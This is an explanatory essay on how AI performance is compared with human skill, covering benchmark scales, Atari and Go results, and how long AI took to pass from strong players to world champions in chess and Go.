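|---|---|
| Normal, with an average of 100 and an SD of 15 | 1.3 times |
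| Output doubles with each SD of skill | 7 times |
| Power law, where ten times the output is a hundred times rarer | 150 times |

The power law is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are far more common than on a normal curve. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in 2012 that individual performance is usually distributed this way. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and counted things like publications, awards and election wins. A power law fitted 186 of the samples better than a normal curve.

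In 2014 James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied that the counts themselves produced much of the skew. Awards and articles in leading journals are rare, so most people have none or one, and a few have several. Many of the samples also contained only people who had already succeeded in their field. They argued that job performance looks much closer to normal when researchers rate a whole range of behaviour across everyone doing a job. Aguinis revised the original claim in 2017, when he, Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley compared more types of distribution and found that a pure power law was seldom the best fit. Most samples had tails heavier than a normal curve's, but they thinned out faster than a power law's.

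The critics are probably right about ordinary jobs, where a person can serve only so many customers in a day. But the original finding still matters in fields where people compete for rare successes. Redwood Research's essay similarly claims that the best AI researcher at a company achieves much more than the median one, though this is its author's impression, not a measurement.

A hard test can stretch differences in the same way, as in the Putnam competition where a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. Suppose a contestant's performance varies from problem to problem by 1 SD around their usual skill, and they solve a problem when their performance exceeds its difficulty. On a problem of average difficulty, the +2SD human succeeds 97.7% of the time and the best person in a million practically always. On a problem whose difficulty equals the best person's skill, the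 best person succeeds half the time and the +2SD human about once in 470 attempts. The two people are 2.86 SD apart in both cases, but their success rates differ by about 2 percentage points on the first problem and by a factor of more than 200 on the second.

Knowing that the best human did a hundred times better than an AI system isn't enough to tell how far behind in skill the system is. AI Impacts says such multiples may partly reflect training or persistence instead of underlying ability. Luck and reputation also contribute to them, since a famous scientist can more easily get money and assistants for the next project.

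### Atari programs and world records

Atari video games are a good example of how the choice between a skilled person and the best player can change the verdict on an AI system. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games from the screen image and the score. They compared it with a professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes. Researchers report such results as a normalised score:

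normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program that does only as well as random button-pressing scores 0%, and one that matches the tester scores 100%. DQN scored far above 100% on some games, and for years researchers called programs with such results "superhuman".

In 2019 Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde argued that one tester with two hours of practice poorly represented human ability, and proposed human world records as the standard. Replacing the tester's scores with these records in the formula greatly changes DQN's results.

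| Game | Tester | DQN | World record | DQN compared with the tester | DQN compared with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 4.3 | 71.8 | 100 | 1,707% | 72% |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 401 | 864 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Video Pinball | 17,298 | 42,684 | 89,218,328 | 2,539% | 0.03% |

In Video Pinball, the tester scored only about 6% more than random play, so almost any improvement produced a huge percentage. The record is more than 5,000 times the tester's score.

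Comparing programs with human records is harsh because a record is the best round anyone has ever registered, while the tester's figures are averages over many rounds. DQN also had only five minutes per round, and a good player can keep scoring for hours in a game like Video Pinball. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit for the programs they tested themselves, but their own program, among the strongest of its time, still fell short of the record on most games.

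In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester's scores on all 57 games of the enlarged standard set, and many people took this to mean that AI had mastered Atari. By a later count, it had beaten the human world record on only 18 of them. Agent57 was therefore superhuman on every game when compared with the tester, but on fewer than a third when compared with the record holders. In 2023, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a program that beat 24 of the records.

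Nobody has measured where the tester ranked among people who play these games. After two hours of practice, the tester was surely better than most adults, who have never played them, but may have been far below the +2SD player among enthusiasts. Comparing AI systems with a measured +2SD player would have been more informative than comparing them with the tester or the record, but it would have required testing hundreds of people on 57 games.

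### The case for each comparison

One reason to prefer the +2SD human is that researchers can estimate this person's level from a sample. If scores are normally distributed, a random sample of 1,000 people gives an estimate of the 97.7th percentile that is within about 0.17 SD of the true value 95% of the time. The same sample has a one in a thousand chance of including the best player in a population of a million. To compare an AI system with the best player, researchers have to find that person and persuade them to take part, and for most kinds of work nobody knows who the best player is.

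A single retirement can also change the level of the best active player. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* lists Carlsen at 2841 in June 2026, 49 points ahead of the next two players. If he gave up chess, the top active human rating would drop by 49 points, and a program rated 2800 would move from below the best human to above. The average and SD of several hundred thousand players would hardly change.

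The +2SD human is a stable reference point only if the population and the scale stay the same. In chess, at least, the best player's rating has been more stable in recent years. Between the two groups of chess players in the table, the +2SD rating fell by 161 points, while Carlsen's changed by about four.

The best player is also a useful benchmark because their results show the highest level people have reached. Thousands of people may still be able to do everything that an AI system that beats the +2SD human does. When a system beats the best player on a task that many people have worked hard at, it has probably done something no person can, and human results no longer help predict what it might do next.

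The choice between the +2SD human and the best player as a benchmark should depend on how individual results contribute to a task's total value. A hospital with thousands of ordinary X-rays to read benefits from every correct reading, and the best radiologist in the world could read only a tiny share of them. An AI system at the level of the +2SD radiologist would be better than nearly everyone the hospital could hire, so its distance from the world's best matters little to the hospital's decision.

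In mathematics, a single proof settles a problem. If a problem takes someone at +4.5 SD to solve, a field of two million people has about seven who could do it, and the 45,000 others above +2SD may never solve it, however long they try. Many AI systems at +2SD could fail too. Similarly, finding one flaw in a widely used encryption method can be enough to make it unsafe. For tasks like these, a system better than 97.7% of experts may contribute almost nothing, and the useful comparison is with the few people who have solved such problems before.

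## Putting people and AI systems on one ability scale

A percentile ranks an AI system among the people who took one test. Developers run each new model on dozens of benchmarks, but most people in the published records have taken only one, and scientists and crowd workers have usually taken different ones. To combine these results, researchers estimate every test-taker's ability and every test's difficulty on a single scale.

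### Ability and difficulty on one line

Psychologists do this for exam questions with an item response model. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The slope sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a slope of 1, two people would have these chances:

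| Difficulty of the question | Person with ability 0 | Person with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| +2 | 12% | 50% |

This is the Elo formula in different units, with the question in place of the opponent. At a slope of 1, one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess puzzles, which can have Elo ratings as players do.

Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance. A computer adjusts them until the predicted chances fit the recorded answers as closely as possible.

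The method can compare test-takers who have never taken the same test. Suppose a group of experts takes only test A and scores 73%, while an older AI system scores 50% on it. On test B, the older system scores 12% and a new system scores 50%. If both tests have a slope of 1, the experts are one unit above the older system and the new system is two units above it, so the new system is one unit above the experts.

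That conclusion depends on an unchecked prediction that the experts would score 27% on test B. If test B consists of pictures that confuse AI systems but hardly any people, the experts might score 95%, and the new system would be far behind them on that test.

### Joining 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same curve to put AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Because many developers publish only total scores, the researchers treated each benchmark as if it were a single question and predicted a model's total score instead of its chance of answering one question correctly. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark.

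The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense sentence puzzles, and gave that benchmark a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

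These numbers are hard to interpret by themselves, so the researchers compared them with METR's time horizons. Across the models with both figures, an increase of one unit on the ability scale corresponded to tasks that take people about 40 times as long.

A single number predicted most scores fairly well, but some predictions were consistently off. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model had answered any new questions.

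### Groups of people as test-takers

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to this scale. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them into tiers and entered each tier as if it were another AI model.

| Tier | Capability | Examples of the people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | Crowd workers answering school science questions |
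| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Scientists answering GPQA Diamond questions outside their own field |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Scientists answering GPQA Diamond questions in their own field |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | The FrontierMath teams, with all their solved problems counted together |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

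Claude 3 Opus was just above the Skilled Generalist, Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the Domain Expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. It had scored 2.65 in the original study. Adding data shifts the whole scale slightly, so figures from the two versions can't be mixed.

The tiers are averages, and the scale doesn't estimate how much people within a tier differ. It can show that a model matches the average expert, but not how far above that average an expert two standard deviations higher would score. The Top Performer comes closest to a best player, but its score is based on the mathematician's result and the top GeoBench player's, and no one person is known to have achieved both.

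A reader objected that models can't have passed average people, generalists and experts, since people in all three groups still have jobs. The lab replied that its claim covers only well-defined technical and scientific questions, on which experts had scored lower than the models under time limits. Both points are reasonable. Someone who reads only that a model has reached "Domain Expert" will probably think the lab is claiming much more than it is.

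The lab had also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks before calculating these figures, because what people find hard on those benchmarks differs from what AI systems find hard. When the lab put the 8 benchmarks back, the Average Human rose above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

The Average Human ranked above expert groups because the benchmarks' difficulties were estimated mainly from AI results. Three volunteers scored 100% on a test of simple physics in pictures, and nine people without special training scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. AI models had struggled with both tests, so the calculation treated them as hard and gave average people a lot of credit for doing well. Experts got no such credit because almost all their scores came from difficult science questions. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with its own guesses, most of the expert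 groups moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human still ranked too high.

Removing the eight benchmarks restored the expected order of the people. It also removed many of the tasks on which people had the largest lead over AI, so the resulting scale makes the models look better than a scale that included them would.

### Hard questions before easy ones

People usually learn easy things before hard ones. A chemist who can solve a PhD-level problem learned school chemistry first, and learned which way a ball rolls years before that. A strong student therefore gets most of the questions right that a weak student does, and a single ability score predicts both students' results fairly well.

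AI models don't learn in this order. They train on huge collections of text, which explain chemistry at length but may seldom mention what every reader already knows about balls. This may partly explain why models often succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at ones people find easy. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that models can solve extremely hard college mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic.

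An AI system's position on the scale depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a person answers 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly, while an AI system answers 60% and 70% correctly. On a test with equal numbers of each, the AI system wins by 65% to 55%. If four fifths of the questions are easy, the person wins by 76% to 62%, even though both tests are accurate. Two people could also swap places, but it's less common because the person who is better at the hard questions is usually at least as good at the easy ones.

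The order of difficulty for people still has a lot in common with the order for models. Romero and Martínez-Plumed point to evidence that models, like people, fail more often as sums get longer and anagrams get harder, and that models do worse on software tasks that take people longer. A single scale can therefore work well within one kind of task, but it works less well across chemistry, common sense and computer use.

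### Four skills instead of one

By the end of August 2026 the policy lab had replaced the single ability with four. Each benchmark now has a weight for each skill, and the expected score is:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the weights, d is the difficulty, and S is the same S-shaped curve as before. The guessing floor, g, is 0.25 for a test with four options per question. Because a puzzle test and a chemistry test can have different weights, the formula can now describe a person who beats a model on one and loses to it on the other.

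The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract or visual puzzles | Probably above the Average Human, around the Skilled Generalist, below the experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every tier |
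| Agentic Capabilities | Long software projects and freelance work | Reaching the Skilled Generalist |
| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

The science result is less impressive than it looks. On the hazardous-chemistry questions, experts scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%, but the questions cover a whole field, and few chemists know all of it. The fit places every model since 2023 above every human tier on this skill, which is not a credible description of how well those models did science. The lab says the skill has more to do with breadth of recall than with research.

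The position on Fluid Intelligence may already be out of date. In September, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, a similar test.

The four-skill model predicted scores that the lab had held back far better than a single-skill version did. But the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. With so little data, many sets of abilities fit about equally well, and repeated runs gave different answers.

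The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new release in a family of models was probably better than the last, though the data could outweigh this assumption. With these assumptions, all the runs produced the same four skills.

The lab thus assumed the order of the human tiers rather than finding it. That assumption is safe for science questions but less obvious for computer use, where some of the "generalists" were computer-science students. A chemistry professor could well be worse than those students at operating unfamiliar software.

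Even then, the human tiers came out differently in four of the ten runs. They were much lower on Agentic Capabilities, so models would soon be above every tier, and somewhat higher on Fluid Intelligence, where the best models were still below the Average Human. These runs fit the scores as well as the other six did. The six-to-four split doesn't show which answer is more likely, because it depends partly on where each run happened to start. More human scores would help most, especially on long computer tasks, where the tiers are based on a handful of measurements.

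### A percentile for each mental ability

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a ten-part profile based on psychology rather than existing benchmarks. Eight of its parts are basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

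People and AI systems would take a set of tests for each of ten abilities, and each system would get a separate percentile for each ability. An item response model could combine the tests within one ability, but the ten percentiles would not be averaged. An average could hide a weakness, for example when a system is at the 99th percentile for memory but the 20th for social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also describe two hypothetical systems weaker than the one at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities. One is below the human median on at least one ability and would probably struggle with some everyday tasks. The other is above the median on all ten.

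Most people are not above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure is higher. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities (0 means unrelated, 1 means they rise and fall together exactly), it would be one person in eleven. On the same assumptions, about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. A system with that profile would be more like a person with rare all-round ability than like the top scorer among a hundred people on one test.

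A profile also needs good tests, which don't yet exist for several abilities. The researchers see large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so models may have trained on the answers. The researchers' example profiles are illustrations, not measurements of real systems.

### Levels based on the world's population

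On the scales that Romero and Martínez-Plumed propose, a question's level depends on p, the share of the world's population that would get it right:

level = −log_B(p)

B is the constant factor between levels. If B is 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. A task that only people above +2SD can do is at about level 1.6, and one that a single person among eight billion can do is at about 9.9. The scale therefore keeps the +2SD human and the best player far apart, whereas percentiles put them close together.

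The levels apply to the 18 kinds of demand in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every kind of demand. A question might need level 4 logical reasoning and no understanding of other people. A system with only level 2 logical reasoning will probably fail it, even if it is strong in other areas.

The weak point is p, the share of everyone alive who would answer a question correctly, which the researchers get from language models. In one question from the PISA school tests, students work out a man's walking speed from a formula, and 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. The language model has to estimate the share for everyone alive, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

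To check such estimates, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. They did this for ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, and for the TIMSS school assessment. The table compares the models' estimates with the simplest alternative, using the subgroup's own rate unchanged.

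| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the language models (percentage points) | 3.0 to 4.3 | 12.1 to 16.4 |
| Average error of the subgroup's own rate | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| Correlation with the true rates, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with the true rates, subgroup's own rate | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models cut the error by more than a third. On TIMSS, the best of them was barely more accurate than making no adjustment, and all five did worse at telling which questions were harder. The comparison is rough, since the averages don't cover exactly the same cases.

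The TIMSS result matters more for a scale of the whole world, because TIMSS covers dozens of countries, while three quarters of the people in the main ICAR sample lived in the United States. When Romero and Martínez-Plumed sorted the TIMSS countries by how well the method worked, the correlation averaged 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia. In a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the language models' estimates were almost unrelated to how hard the questions were. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance rather than random failure. Even so, it is a problem for a world scale, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

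Neither check tests the step from schoolchildren or internet users to all of humanity, because there are no true answers to compare against. An error in that step directly shifts the scale. For example, if a language model estimates p at 3% when the true value is 10%, it places the question at level 1.5 instead of 1.

The estimates also suggest that the difficulty added by each level varies between abilities. The researchers had assumed that each level would make success 10 times rarer for every ability. They found a factor of about 32 for volume (the amount of work in a question), about 5 for knowledge and only 1.6 for comprehension. Going up five levels would therefore make success about 33 million times rarer for volume, 3,400 times rarer for knowledge and 10 times rarer for comprehension. Until researchers correct for this, a model at level 4 in both knowledge and comprehension isn't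 equally far ahead of people in the two. The population is also easier to beat than it sounds, since it includes babies and people with dementia.

### Go programs that lose to amateurs

Skill can be uneven even within one game. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

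The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above human strength. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture. More computation helped a little, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

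The attacker is a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the project's researchers, beat it in both their games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page of game records, *Human games*.

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) and headlines called Pelrine an amateur. But Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank, so he was much stronger than an ordinary club player.

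No single rating can describe these results. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games is about 620 points stronger than the opponent. The attacker would therefore rank about 620 points above KataGo, which ranks above every professional, yet the attacker loses to a novice. Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which isn't true here.

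KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

| Defence | Results of new attackers |
|---|---|
| KataGo practises from ring positions | Won up to 92% of games, and 56% against the version of May 2024 when it searched very deeply |
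| Nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo train against each other in turn | Won up to 90% of games, and 42% when the program searched very deeply |
| A new Go program built on a different kind of neural network | Won 78% of games, even when the program searched very deeply |

Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring trick. People can hardly tell these variants apart and easily defend against all of them, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. One attacker exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a fast setting.

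The defences made attacks harder. One attacker beat the program from the nine training rounds in 81% of games at a fast setting, but in only 4% when the program could examine eight times as many positions. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, also reports a drop for an attack on the December 2023 version, from 65% to 27% with a much deeper search. But the attackers still took little computing power to train, in some cases less than 5% of what had gone into the program they beat. They also remained poor players. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had beaten them "fairly easily". KataGo has kept training since 2024, so its weaknesses today may be different.

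KataGo is still better than the best human player at Go as people normally play it. Its rating describes results against opponents who try to play well, and a professional who uses it to analyse games can rely on that rating. But the rating poorly predicts results against an opponent who looks for the program's worst positions and steers every game towards them. The same problem affects any AI system that faces people who want it to fail, such as a fraud detector or a spam filter.

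The attackers could practice without limit against an opponent that never changed, an advantage no human champion would give them. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably not lose a second one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might also need to adapt, by updating itself while someone is still working out how to beat it.

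## How long AI takes to pass from good players to the best

Chess programs took about 15 years to get from the level of a player two standard deviations above the mean to a match win over the world champion. In programming contests, AI models took about one year to get from roughly the same level to outscoring the best university team in the world. Long before the programming result, people disagreed about how long this progress should take.

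Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machine minds, because human brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments. He thought people mistakenly put the two at opposite ends of the scale because they only deal with other people. If he is right, Scott Alexander wrote in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an AI that took ten years to get from a chimpanzee's level to an ordinary person's might reach Einstein's the next day.

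Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will move quickly through the range of human ability. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending one takes an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast car. An inventor whose first car has just reached two miles per hour still has to do that design work. Similarly, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, people will differ widely even if better minds are hard to design.

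Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to pass quickly from good players to the best, but it doesn't show that the passage will be slow. The evidence for a slow passage comes from the history of AI in particular tasks.

### Five recorded crossings

In October 2020, AI Impacts published estimates of how long AI had taken to get from beginner level to the top of the human range, or near it.

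| Task | Beginner mark | Top mark | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program rated about 800, 1957 | A program's rating passes the human record, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Programs better than beginners, by 1987 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | A program shown on television, 1956 | Chinook draws six games with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
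| StarCraft | Programs able to beat a new player, 1998 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | Fewer errors than a typical untrained person, 2012 | Fewer errors than one trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The evidence for when AI reached beginner level is weak. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its 1957 rating from a chart that gives no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, seven years before the first complete chess program. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses, because early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. They could have passed beginners at any time between 1968, when the first one appeared, and 1987. Crossing the human range in Go therefore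 took between 30 and 49 years.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates how well the 1956 program played partly from a reported rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration to shareholders. The point at which AI reached the top of the human range is also uncertain, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from his match against Chinook because of illness, with the score tied after six draws.

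The StarCraft figure spans two games, since the programs of 1998 played the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played its sequel. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the beginner mark on conversations with people who write such programs. AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, finished about 13th in that year's professional circuit. Many observers attributed AlphaStar's win to faster and more accurate control than any person could manage, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considered this explanation mostly correct. DeepMind limited the later version to 22 actions in five seconds, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. About 180 people in Europe still ranked above that version. These results give no date at which AI passed the best StarCraft player.

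ImageNet is the only fast crossing on the list, and its human range is based on very few people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people named between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, got 84.7%, beating the median person but not the best of the five. The one trained person had practised on a few hundred pictures and had an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody competes at naming ImageNet pictures, so a talented person with years of practice might do much better. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* measures the time from twice the trained person's error rate to half of it, and gets four years instead of three.

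The same work gives 18 years for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. That period runs from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. The end point is very strict, as Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so there is little record of when the programs passed beginners.

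### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found the record of slow progress convincing and looked for ways to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's argument.

He doubted that the harmful mutations Grace cited were enough, because a mouse would still be much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. A simpler objection in games is that a player rated 800 can gain a thousand points through study, with no change in genes, so much of the range that chess programs crossed reflects players' training.

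Alexander also suggested that brains are badly suited to chess. He compared a chess player to a child whose powerful computer only runs Minecraft and who must build a calculator out of the game's blocks. If so, the worst players would play almost as badly as possible, and AI would take a long time to cross the human range in chess but not in tasks that brains evolved for. The three years AI took on ImageNet partly fit this idea, though many human errors there come from confusing similar breeds of dog, which evolution did little to prepare people to tell apart. Physical skills don't fit the idea. AI Impacts judged that robots were in the fumbling part of the human range on some tasks and would not leave it soon, and in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

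A third possibility is that an AI system is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance stays in the human range for years. Self-driving cars had excellent reflexes and never got lost, but they handled ice and animals on the road badly. Later evidence supports this explanation better than the others. KataGo is stronger than any professional but still lost to a simple trick, and the Policy Lab needed four separate skills to describe how models compare with people.

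Alexander still found it odd that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a level within the human range. A commenter on his essay gave the good answer that people only hold contests that both sides might win. If AI goes from hopeless to unbeatable in a few months, there may never be a famous match to record, so a list of crossings drawn from famous matches will contain too many slow ones.

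Finally, the human range may really be wide. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie among people. Brain size offers weak support, though it is a poor measure of intelligence. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 is nearly as large as the gap of 550 between the smallest of these brains and a big chimpanzee's.

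*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that language models passed good 13- and 14-year-old students, roughly the top fifth, in 2023 and 2024 wherever a comparison was possible. By 2024 or 2025 they knew enough for most questions that require graduate-level knowledge. That is fast, but the human range could still be wide for general abilities too, because AI can cross a wide range in a short time if it improves quickly enough. Yudkowsky's claim was about the distance between designs and Grace's data are in years, so a forecaster also needs to know how fast AI is improving to get from one to the other.

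### Chess from the +2SD player to the champion

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives an average chess rating of about 1500 and an SD of 300 to 350, which puts the +2SD player between 2100 and 2200. Similarly, US Chess's *2002 Regular Rating Distribution Chart* (2002) and *USCF Ratings Distribution Charts* (2004) both put a rating of 2200, where the master class begins, at about the 98th percentile of all members. If the distribution was similar in the early 1980s, the first computer with a master's rating was very close to the +2SD player.

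| Year | Program | Rating | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | Beginner |
| 1968 | Mac Hack VI | 1529 | Average American tournament player |
| 1978 | Chess 4.6 | 2040 | Slightly below the +2SD player |
| 1981–1983 | Cray Blitz and Belle | about 2250 | About the +2SD player |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2550 | Grandmaster |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2860 in the match | Beats the world champion |
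| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Above the human record |

Sources differ on which computer first became a chess master. According to some, Cray Blitz reached a rating of 2258 in 1981. The Computer History Museum's *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982) names Belle as the first, in 1982, while others date Belle's master rating to 1983.

Grandmaster level is easier to date. Deep Thought had a rating of 2550 in November 1988, according to *ACM ComputerChessWall*, and beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that year. Time reported that it won a $10,000 Fredkin Prize for the first computer with a grandmaster rating, though the Chessprogramming wiki puts the threshold at international master. Its results were uneven. At one tournament it beat Igor Ivanov, a player about as strong as the average grandmaster, but hardware and software bugs left it tied for eighteenth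 place (Berliner 1989, *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*). In October 1989 Kasparov beat it in both games of a short match.

If programs reached the +2SD level in 1982, the last stretch took 15 of the 40 years from 1957 to the 1997 match, or 24 of the 49 years from 1957 to Rybka's rating. A program rated 2200 was still about 650 points below Kasparov's record of 2851, or about a third of the distance from 800 to that record. So the last third of the distance took between three eighths and half of the time.

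The two end points differ because Deep Blue was a one-off machine with special chips, while the 2006 date comes from a Swedish list that rates programs on ordinary computers. In 1997, typical programs still often lost to people. At a tournament in The Hague that year, 50 computers scored 151½ points to 148½ for 50 people, and the best person won all six games. Programs on ordinary computers drew their matches with leading players in 2002 and 2003 and won decisively in 2005 and 2006. Machines thus took about a decade to go from beating the champion once to beating everyone reliably.

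### Go from strong amateur to champion

Early progress in Go was even slower. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. Programs improved quickly after about 2006, when programmers began having them choose moves by playing out thousands of partly random games from each position. One of them, Zen, reached 5 dan, an advanced amateur rank, on the KGS Go server in 2011. That is probably near the +2SD level among regular players, though this is an estimate that isn't based on a count of players.

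AlphaGo added neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to judge positions and suggest moves. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol five months later and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

Passing from good players to the best therefore took five or six years, at most a fifth of the more than 30 years it took to cross the whole range of human skill. Going from the first professional to the best took less than two years.

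A 3–0 win doesn't by itself show that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke, but Grace adds a check based on a later version. That version, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke. If results carry over between opponents, the new version was better than Ke unless the old one had less than an 11% chance of winning each game against him. Even with an 11% chance, the old version would win three games in a row only about once in 750 attempts.

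### Programming contests and forecasting

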